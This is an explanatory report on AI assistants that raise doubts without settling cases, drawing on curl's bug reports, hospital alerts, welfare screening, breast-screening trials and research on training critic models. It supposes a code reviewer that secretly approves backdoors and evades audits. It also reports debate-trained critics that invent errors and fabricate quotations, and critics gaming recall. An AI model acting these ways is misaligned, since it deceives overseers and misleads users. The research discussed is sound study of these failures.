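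The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to work the reports had displaced, reviewing proposed features and improving neglected parts of the code. No emergency arose, although nobody could yet say whether attackers had benefited.

By November 2026, invented reports had practically disappeared, but the flood of credible ones continued. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities since the start of the year, according to Stenberg. On 5 November, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reported the maintainers' verdicts:

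| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Whether this was a good batch depends on what counts as a correct doubt. The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, a precision of 91%, but only 11% of its reports were accurate as written. Most of the problems were theoretical, and no user had run into them. The only completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

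When Stenberg wrote about the batch, 11 reported bugs still had no fix, and the findings were so trivial that Stenberg was thinking of leaving the programme if this continued. But a researcher at Anthropic using the same scanner had recently found one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The flaw was very hard to exploit, but the maintainers released the fix weeks ahead of schedule. Anyone who had learned to ignore the scanner because its findings were usually minor would have missed this flaw.

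### True doubts compete with one another

OpenAI's rule assumes the reader has time for each comment. A busy reader who checks one doubt must leave another unchecked or their own search unfinished, so a doubt is worth raising only if checking it does more good than what the reader would otherwise have done.

The best order for raising doubts depends on the expected benefit per minute of checking, so a less likely doubt can deserve attention first if the person can settle it quickly. Suppose a reviewer has 20 minutes to spare. Checking one doubt would take all 20 minutes and has a 60% chance of saving 100 minutes. Five other doubts would take 4 minutes each to check, and each check has a 20% chance of saving 100 minutes. Leaving aside the extra harm from false alarms, checking the first doubt saves 60 minutes on average, while checking the other five saves a total of 100.

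So assistants can also save readers' attention by writing better. Stenberg complains that AI reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, even when the problem is simple. Stenberg says that in a good report, a person first explains the problem briefly. But AI reports now usually include working demonstrations of the flaw, which make them easier to check. If a maintainer needs 10 minutes to read a report and 5 to run its demonstration, cutting the reading to 2 minutes would let them check about twice as many reports in the same time.

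### Ways to limit the number of doubts

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, as curl has done. It now requires more before it calls something even a low-severity vulnerability, and it treats implausible cases as ordinary bugs. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a similar change at a medical centre where prescribers had been getting 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Stricter criteria cut the number of alerts by 75%, and prescribers accepted the new system better.

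Better acceptance doesn't show that the significant alerts were kept. About 4 of the original 48 were significant, and the new system would raise about 12. If those 12 include all 4, a third of the alerts now matter. If the cut removed 2 of the 4, doctors might be just as pleased with the quieter system while patients were less safe. Someone has to check a sample of the suppressed alerts to see whether significant ones were lost. Removing repeats is a safer place to start. Ancker and colleagues found that more than a quarter of reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient, though a repeat may still be useful if a serious problem remains unresolved.

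Severity tiers let people deal with urgent doubts first. Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more people can help, and to report only more serious ones privately. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. The policy suits the project's workload because more than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity.

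But tiers help only if the ratings are accurate. The scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings low and one medium, and even those ratings were too high for 41 of the findings. A "low" label also partly clears a finding, as a low risk score does, so a strict one-directional design could mark only the doubts that need an immediate response and leave the rest unranked. In hospitals, tiers, mandatory reasons for overrides and software that learns which alerts to suppress have shown promise only in single-site studies, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

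Batching doubts reduces interruptions without discarding any of them. If 12 doubts arrive separately during the day and each breaks concentration for 5 minutes, the interruptions take up an hour. Delivering them in two batches would cut that to 10 minutes. Batching also makes duplicates easier to spot. But a batch can be too large, and Stenberg entered the scanner's 45 reports into the project's public tracker over several days to spare the team. Urgent doubts also have to bypass the batch, since a warning about a drug interaction is no use after the patient has taken the drug.

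A stricter option is a fixed budget, which limits how many doubts the assistant may raise per item or per week. In the earlier example of a proposal with 20 real faults, an assistant with a budget of five could raise both of the serious ones if it chose well. But models have been poor at telling which problems matter when judging research.

The limit on doubts should be a maximum, because an assistant that has to raise five doubts about everything will invent some about sound work. It should be lower when the reader has less time, so that a reviewer with 50 changes to check in a day doesn't get five comments on each. The assistant also has to say when the limit has made it leave doubts out, because a list that stops at five without explanation looks complete. A note such as "Fifteen further doubts not shown" gives the reviewer a reason to look harder or send the work back.

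## What does it cost to add scrutiny and withhold answers?

An assistant that can only raise doubts takes up reviewers' time and can also burden the people those doubts concern. For example, a reviewer who sends work back because of an unresolved doubt saves their own time but takes up the author's. The assistant also withholds correct answers that might have saved work or prevented mistakes.

### Who pays for a false doubt?

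The safety argument assumed that the default action for an item with an unresolved doubt does no harm. That is truer in some settings than in others:

| Doubt | Default action | Cost if the doubt is false |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor's cooling may be failing | Shut the reactor down | The operator loses electricity sales |
| A mammogram may show cancer | Call the woman back | A healthy woman has tests and a worrying wait |
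| A treatment may be unnecessary | Withhold approval | The patient waits and may get worse |
| A welfare application may be wrong | Investigate the applicant | An honest person comes under suspicion |

An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive, but a shut-down reactor is normally safer than a running one, so raising a doubt is the cautious choice.

The same is mostly true in breast screening, though the burden falls on patients. In a Swedish trial (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*), radiologists using ordinary screening called back 1,027 of 52,872 women and found 262 cancers. About 765 women therefore had further tests that found no cancer.

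Withholding medical treatment until a doubt is resolved can harm the patient. Under prior authorization, a doctor needs an insurer's agreement before providing certain kinds of care. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI for prior authorization, which officials say can reduce fraud and contain costs. But Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have found the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. If a doubt takes two weeks to resolve, a patient who needs treatment now has in effect been denied it for two weeks.

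Suspicion of fraud can do even more harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm without meaningful human oversight flagged non-Dutch nationals as possible fraudsters more often than Dutch nationals. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes evictions, mental health problems and divorces among those affected.

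The rule that OpenAI's researchers used to decide when a code comment is worth making can also count the time lost by a person under suspicion. In the earlier example, a correct comment saved 120 minutes, checking a comment took 5, and a false alarm wasted another 10, so a comment had to be right at least 11.5% of the time. Suppose the person under suspicion also loses 100 minutes to each false alarm, collecting bank statements and attending a meeting. A false alarm then wastes 110 minutes beyond the checking, and the threshold rises to (5 + 110) ÷ (120 + 110), or 50%. An organisation that counts only its own staff's time will raise many doubts that do more harm than good.

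Organisations can also change the default. An insurer could pay for a treatment and review the claim afterwards, and a city could pay benefits while it investigates. Unfounded doubts would then do less harm, but organisations might struggle to recover money they shouldn't have paid.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, city employees screen welfare applications for mistakes and pass the worrying ones to an investigator. The city built a machine-learning model called Smart Check to do this first screening. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias, and do better than its caseworkers.

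Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information and sent every application that scored above 0.56 for investigation, but it couldn't reject anyone. The City of Amsterdam said in the Dutch government's algorithm register that an employee would check flagged applications. That check was a burden, because investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

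The city took more precautions than most. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and it left out gender and ethnic background, though other information could still act as proxies. It then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

Testing for bias required the city to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

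| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. This can happen because the two groups had been judged worth investigating at different rates, which the figures imply were about 60% for non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% for Dutch ones. When rates differ like this, closing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The difference in rates may itself reflect bias, since the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

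The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who hadn't. This removed most of the gap between nationalities, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

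From June to August 2023, the city ran a pilot in which the retrained model screened all incoming applications and its flags had real consequences. New biases appeared, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly went up, while the share that found a problem barely changed. In late November, the city announced it was shelving the project.

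The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the applications in the training data had warranted investigation, but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. If 7% is the true share, then by Bayes' rule a score that correctly meant a 56% risk when half of applications were faulty would mean a risk of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could have corrected the number of investigations but would not have explained the new biases.

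Smart Check did more than raise doubts, because it replaced the human screening and so in effect cleared any applicant it didn't flag. A person still made the decision about those it flagged, but this did little for the honest ones, because the investigation itself harmed them.

### A law against AI denials

Insurers increasingly use AI to review claims, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). California responded in 2024 with a law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 1120* (2024). Under the law, an insurer's software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so.

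The law has no matching ban on approvals by AI, although its wording leaves some doubt. It reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could include a decision to approve, but that sentence refers to a rule about denials and modifications. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats both restrictions without clarifying whether AI may issue approvals.

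An assistant that only raised doubts could therefore break this law if each doubt delayed a patient's treatment. An assistant that approved clear cases and sent the rest to a clinician would come closer to what the law intends. Unlike an assistant that only raises doubts, California is more cautious about denials than approvals, because a wrongful denial can leave a patient without necessary care. A wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money, although an unnecessary operation also harms the patient.

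The law also limits how long people's doubts can delay care. An insurer must decide within five business days, or within 72 hours if the patient's health faces serious and imminent danger. It may request only information it reasonably needs, and if it denies care, it must give its reasons and the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. But the deadlines start only once the insurer has the information it needs, so a request for one more document can still postpone a decision. An assistant that produces plausible questions at almost no cost would make such requests easier.

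### The value of an answer

People can complain about a false doubt, but they seldom notice when an assistant withholds a correct answer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured what AI answers are worth in fact-checking. In 2024 they asked Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could not, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates against known answers, so about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

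In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate in view. The results showed how often people are right at each value of the estimate, x. Writing this human accuracy as V(x), the AI should decide for itself whenever:

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

The left side is the AI's accuracy if it picks the more likely answer. When the AI's estimate was 50%, it could only guess, but people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by following the AI. The researchers concluded that the AI should decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and that people should decide the rest.

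A second experiment, with 2,000 people, compared several ways of dividing the work. The times are averages over all statements, and statements that the AI decided count as taking no time:

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
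| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

If GPT-4o had decided everything, it would have been right 73.3% of the time, so people still contributed something. But once the AI had decided the clear cases, showing people its estimates on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI had little useful information about those statements. When people made every decision, seeing its estimates added about 3.5 points.

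None of these arrangements tested an assistant that only raises doubts. Such an assistant could warn that a statement might be false but couldn't report that one was probably true. In a task with two possible answers, the warning alone reveals much of the AI's judgment, so the assistant might keep part of the 3.5-point gain. It would lose the automation, which brought the larger gain and saved most of the time.

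People failed to follow good estimates mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and that correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so experts might respond differently from these amateurs.

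Withholding an AI's answers reduces accuracy more when the AI is better. In August 2026, the researchers updated their calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 86.4% of the statements right with web access. Letting people decide the 13.9% of cases where they were expected to do better than the AI would raise this by only about 0.4 points. If people saw the AI's estimates but made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to about 83%. These are predictions based on how people behaved in 2024, and some of the database's labels are wrong or ambiguous. Such labels accounted for 12 of the 20 apparent errors by Sol that the researchers checked.

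### Fewer readers for breast scans

The stakes are much higher in breast screening. Hernström and colleagues report on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI highlighted suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan.

| Result | With AI | Ordinary screening |
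|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back without a cancer being found | About 772 | About 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI cut the number of readings by 44%, while radiologists found more cancers and called back almost the same number of healthy women. The last row, interval cancers, is the best check on missed cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't detect them, either before the next screening or within two years of the last. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

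The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but it doesn't prove that AI reduces missed cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the others might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm.

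If the AI had been strictly barred from settling any case, every scan would still have had two readers, adding about 48,000 readings to the AI group. Radiologists might then have found even more cancers, but the trial didn't test AI marks with two readers throughout. Many screening programmes also lack the staff for the extra readings. England is starting a trial of AI-aided screening with nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

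At least one radiologist still read every scan in MASAI. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, tested a system that classed low-risk scans as normal without any human reading them. The workload fell by 63.6%, and the cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But radiologists called back 14.8% more women, and the system failed the trial's test for recalls. So an AI that clears scans can still increase the burden on healthy women through the scans it passes on to radiologists.

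### When is a ban on settling worth its price?

Defenders of the ban can reply that fact-checking and breast screening are unusually favourable cases, because researchers can find out how often the AI is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had almost 42,000 statements with known answers, and interval cancers reveal many of the tumours that screening missed. There is no comparable record of which research proposals deserve funding. Amsterdam had past decisions to learn from, but they were a poor guide to new applications. Nobody can work out which cases an AI should decide without a way to measure its errors.

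A good record may also be weak evidence if the AI's aims are in question. Suppose a model reviews code correctly except that it deliberately approves a backdoor once in every 10,000 changes. Its measured accuracy would be nearly perfect, and an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen approvals would have less than a 10% chance of including a backdoor. A model that could recognise an audit might also behave well throughout it. A person who reads every change has some chance of noticing the backdoor.

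But keeping people in charge helps only if they check well, and often nobody has measured their errors either. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and wrongly investigated women more often than men. Still, different people make different mistakes, while a single model can repeat the same mistake across a whole city.

The ban can add many hours of reading, as the 1,000 code changes show. The assistant left about 941 changes unflagged, and one of them was flawed. At 15 minutes each, reading them all takes 235 hours, so a reviewer who catches 60% of flaws would spend about 390 hours for each flaw caught. But if the assistant can't recognise the privacy problem that affects all 10 flawed changes, the unflagged changes contain all 10, and the time falls to about 40 hours per flaw caught. A team that can't tell which situation it is in may sensibly do the reading as a precaution if a missed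 flaw would do serious damage.

Banning an AI from settling doubts is worthwhile when wrongly clearing an item could do more harm than the extra checking, and when reviewers have the time and skill to check it. Leaving doubts unresolved must also leave people no worse off than a quick decision would, so a ban is unsuitable for many decisions about benefits and urgent care. The case for a ban is strongest when nobody can verify the AI's accuracy or trust its aims. If its accuracy is well established and its mistakes are minor or easy to reverse, a limited power to settle may be better. For example, an insurer could let AI approve treatments but never refuse them, and a screening programme could let it waive the second reader's review but never the first's.

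## How can a model be trained to raise useful doubts?

Developers can ask any language model for criticism, but much of it may be trivial or false. To train a model to raise better doubts, they need a way to measure how useful a doubt is. The model then learns to do well on that measure, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

### Learning from human critics

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues paid people to write criticisms of summaries, then trained a model to reproduce these examples, a method called supervised learning. To test the model, they asked people to list as many faults in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could adopt or ignore.

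Reviewers who had the model's help listed about 50% more faults, although the largest increase was in minor ones. They might also have accepted wrong criticisms, so the researchers included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted reviewers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted reviewers, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

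A model trained this way is unlikely to raise a criticism that none of its human teachers would have written. It can still help a reviewer who has overlooked something a colleague would have noticed, but it's less likely to find flaws that people in general miss.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models could explain all the flaws they could detect. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used people's ratings of how serious the model's written criticisms were. On summaries and 3-SAT, the first method picked better answers, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The second method did better on addition and a reading test.

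The gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it may have an innocent cause. A model might recognise a careless writer's style and expect a flaw without knowing what it is. Whatever the cause, the assistant can give the reviewer only an unexplained flag.

### Planting bugs

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic on harder work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

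The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. This was easier than ranking critiques of ordinary code, because they knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings. They then used its scores to train the critic by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse.

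CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers also compared critiques of code in which ChatGPT had made its own mistakes:

| Who wrote the critique | Thoroughness | Invented or petty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
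| CriticGPT alone | High | Most |
| Contractor editing CriticGPT's critique | About as high | In between |

The contractors removed some but not all of CriticGPT's false alarms, so the premise that people drop every wrong doubt was only partly right.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of such answers. The 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT criticised, not all those first rated flawless.

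CriticGPT can also search for a better critique before showing one. It generates 28 candidates and picks the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique scores higher. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. A team can therefore raise the bonus to make the critic more thorough without retraining it, but the critic will also invent more bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for the people using the critiques.

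### Rewarding successful corrections

Since 2025, many researchers have trained critics on the results of their critiques instead of on human opinions of them. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used programming problems with automatic tests. One model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. The critic earns a reward if the revised program passes the tests, so nobody has to judge the comment itself.

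Out of every 1,000 difficult problems, the first model solved about 79 without help. A critic that had only imitated example critiques led it to fix 35 wrong programs but break 30 correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the critic led it to fix 47 and break 8 or 9. The share of correct programs that the model broke in response to the critic fell from more than a third to about a tenth.

The choice of reward strongly affects how a critic behaves. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried several rewards on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the critic for every right final answer, it became too cautious and left many errors uncorrected. When they rewarded it five times as much for fixing a wrong answer as for leaving a right one intact, it became too aggressive and turned more right answers into wrong ones.

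A short calculation shows why. Suppose a criticism is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and answers never change without criticism. The critic then does best to criticise whenever the chance of an error is above a certain threshold:

| Outcome | Reward for a right final answer | Reward for corrections | Reward in *ReCrit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer becomes right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
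| Right answer stays right | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Right answer becomes wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong answer stays wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Criticise if the chance of an error is above | 50% | 17% | 59% |

The last column comes from *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to re-examine scientific answers and punishes them for abandoning a correct one.

Moving the threshold for raising a doubt only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. Xi and colleagues found that each of their rewards made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers, but worse at judging the other kind. They therefore trained it in two stages, first rewarding it for correctly judging whether an answer was right, and then also for successful revisions. *RefCritic* (2025) combines the same two rewards.

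A model told only to "check your work" may find its mistake by itself, so a successful revision doesn't prove that the critique was good. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

These rewards also encourage a critic to supply the solution, since that is often the surest way to get a program fixed. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the critic explains what is wrong with a program, then recommends the changes that make it work. A programmer may want that, but it is closer to giving an answer than to raising a doubt.

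### Rewarding confirmed flaws

A more direct method is to reward the critic when someone or something confirms the flaw it names. In *RLAC* (2025), one model writes a text or a program, and the critic names a single probable flaw in it. In a biography, this might be a statement the critic thinks is false, which a fact-checking program compares with Wikipedia. The critic earns 1 point if the check confirms the flaw; otherwise the writer earns the point.

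The training was meant to produce better writers, and it did. It raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact, and it used less than a fifth as many checks.

This reward suits an assistant that only raises doubts, because the critic gets no reward for a doubt that nobody can confirm. But the critic has to name a flaw even in sound work, where it gets no reward whatever it does, so it never learns when to raise no doubts. It also gets the same reward for pointing out a wrong birth year as for pointing out a false accusation of murder. And it learns to ignore any flaw that the checker can't recognise, such as the omission of a person's main achievement from a biography that gets every fact right.

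### Rewarding persuasion

If a flaw can't be confirmed automatically, developers can ask a judge, either a person or another model, whether the critique is convincing. But the critic may then learn to convince the judge even when the critique is wrong.

Training a model against an opponent that can reply may reduce this danger. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue about the meaning of long texts. Judges became more accurate when the models had been trained to win debates, but not when the models had been trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

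In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind show what a critic learns from this kind of contest. They had one model solve a mathematics problem and then argue that the solution was wrong. A weaker model voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. When a solution was sound, a critic that admitted it could expect almost nothing, while a critic that claimed an error anyway earned 0.125 if it won just one vote.

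Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time.

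Yet the contest improved the solver. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained against the judge alone, and held up better as training continued. A critic can therefore help train another model and still give people poor advice. This is one reason to separate the two jobs, as OpenAI does with its code reviewers.

Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, using problems with known answers. The critic learned slowly, although a similar critic easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them. The critic could again detect more than it could convey, much as in the experiments with summaries.

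Whether a critic's doubts are useful also depends on the judge that reads them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tried to verify the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

### Rewarding verdicts, counts and caution

Some systems reward only a correct verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a program passes its tests, and gives it +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one. This makes sense if people need only the verdict, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the model's reasons are sound.

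Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models choose the better answer but give flawed reasons. They asked models which of two answers was better and why. In 20–30% of the cases where a leading model chose correctly, its criticisms were flawed. With only two options, a model can often guess right for a bad or trivial reason.

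They then rewarded models for making the same main criticisms as people. The obvious measure is recall, counted here against the human criticisms, but they found that rewarding recall encouraged models to game the measure. A model can raise its recall by listing everything it can think of. Suppose people name two important faults, and the model lists 20, including both. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 10%. Wang and colleagues used the F1 score instead:

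F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The long list scores about 18%, and a critique that names only the two faults scores 100%. But the method counts a true criticism that no person thought of as a mistake, so the model again learns to find what people already find.

Punishing false alarms is another way to discourage long lists, but a heavy penalty produces silence. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for each true flag and loses c points for each false one. It should then raise a flag only if:

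chance of being right > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 point, the critic stays silent unless it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9 points, unless it is more than 90% sure. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, only 15% of flags were right. If the critic couldn't tell which flags were more likely to be right, it would learn to raise none, even with the 1-point penalty, and would miss all 10 flawed changes.

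Developers can work out the penalty for a false comment from the time that comments save or waste. In the earlier example with a threshold of 11.5%, a true comment saved 115 minutes after subtracting the time spent checking it, and a false one wasted 15, so the penalty is 15 ÷ 115, or about 0.13 points. The reward for a true comment also has to rise with the harm it prevents.

### Training good questions

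A question can be useful even if the work it questions turns out to be sound, so it has no answer key. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, call a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. In one of their examples, someone argues that nobody needs sunscreen today because they were fine without it yesterday, and a useful question is whether today's weather will be similar.

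Models are poor judges of which questions are useful. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human annotators agreed at 0.54. Models that applied the same guidelines agreed with people at no more than 0.1, so a critic trained on their judgements would learn from labels close to noise. Agreement rose to 0.57 when a model only had to match each new question with one that people had already labelled. But about a third of new questions had no match, and some of those were useful, so this method too would discourage original questions.

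Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, trained a model to ask questions about scientific papers. They first trained a model to imitate thousands of questions from human reviewers, but its questions matched the reviewers' tone without matching their depth. They then asked experts to mark questions on whether answering took real thought, whether the question cited evidence from the paper, and whether it concerned the paper's actual content. They trained a reward model to predict these marks, which it did with 72% accuracy, and used its predictions as rewards for reinforcement learning.

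In the final test, human-written questions averaged 1.57 out of 3. The trained model scored 0.66, slightly above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60 but below OpenAI's o3 at 0.80. The first criterion is also a doubtful goal for an assistant that only raises doubts. A question that takes real thought may be good for a paper's authors, who have weeks to respond, but a reviewer with ten minutes needs one they can settle quickly.

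Developers can also prompt a model to raise doubts instead of training it to. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a system for student essays in which several prompted generators each write questions about a different kind of weakness. Another prompt then selects one question, first by its relevance to a weakness in the essay and then by whether the student can answer it without outside research. The second criterion is close to a requirement that the doubt be checkable.

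*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for writing tasks with no right answer. The first is a judging model's rating of the critique alone, which may favour critiques that only sound good. The second depends on whether the judging model rates the revised text as better without seeing the critique, which may reward a lucky revision. For the third, the judging model assesses the original text, critique and revision together to determine whether the critique found a real weakness that the revision then fixed. This avoids both problems but still depends on the judging model's preferences.

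When the truth eventually comes out, it is easier to train a model to offer counterhypotheses than to ask open questions. Developers could collect software failures that engineers first misdiagnosed, show the model the mistaken diagnosis and the evidence available at the time, and reward it if the true cause is among its first two suggestions. They would have to mix in failures that engineers diagnosed correctly at once, or the model would learn that the first explanation is always wrong. In those cases, they should penalize the model less for a rival explanation that someone can rule out in five minutes than for one that takes a week to rule out.

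### Keeping verdicts out

Telling a model not to give verdicts won't work for long if training rewards something else. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions. They told others never to suggest that a solution was correct and, if they found no mistake, to point to the part that most deserved the judge's attention. After training, both groups behaved the same way because both were rewarded for winning votes.

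Much of the training described here also teaches models to give verdicts. Xie and colleagues' critic ends every critique by calling the program correct or incorrect, and the revisions stop once the verdict is "correct". *ReviewRL* (2025) rewards an AI reviewer for giving papers the same ratings as people did. Removing verdicts from training might make the doubts less useful, since Xi and colleagues' critics improved when they learned to judge answers first.

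Developers can instead keep the verdict in training and remove it before anyone reads the critique, for example by having the model write it in a separate field that the software deletes. Readers would see no approval or score, but they could still learn something from the model's silence, because it would still use its judgement to decide whether to comment.

Software could accept only comments that quote a passage, state a doubt about it and explain how to check it. CriticGPT already attaches its comments to quoted passages. Training only makes verdicts less likely, but a required format applies to every output, even from a model that has learned to evade the rule against verdicts.

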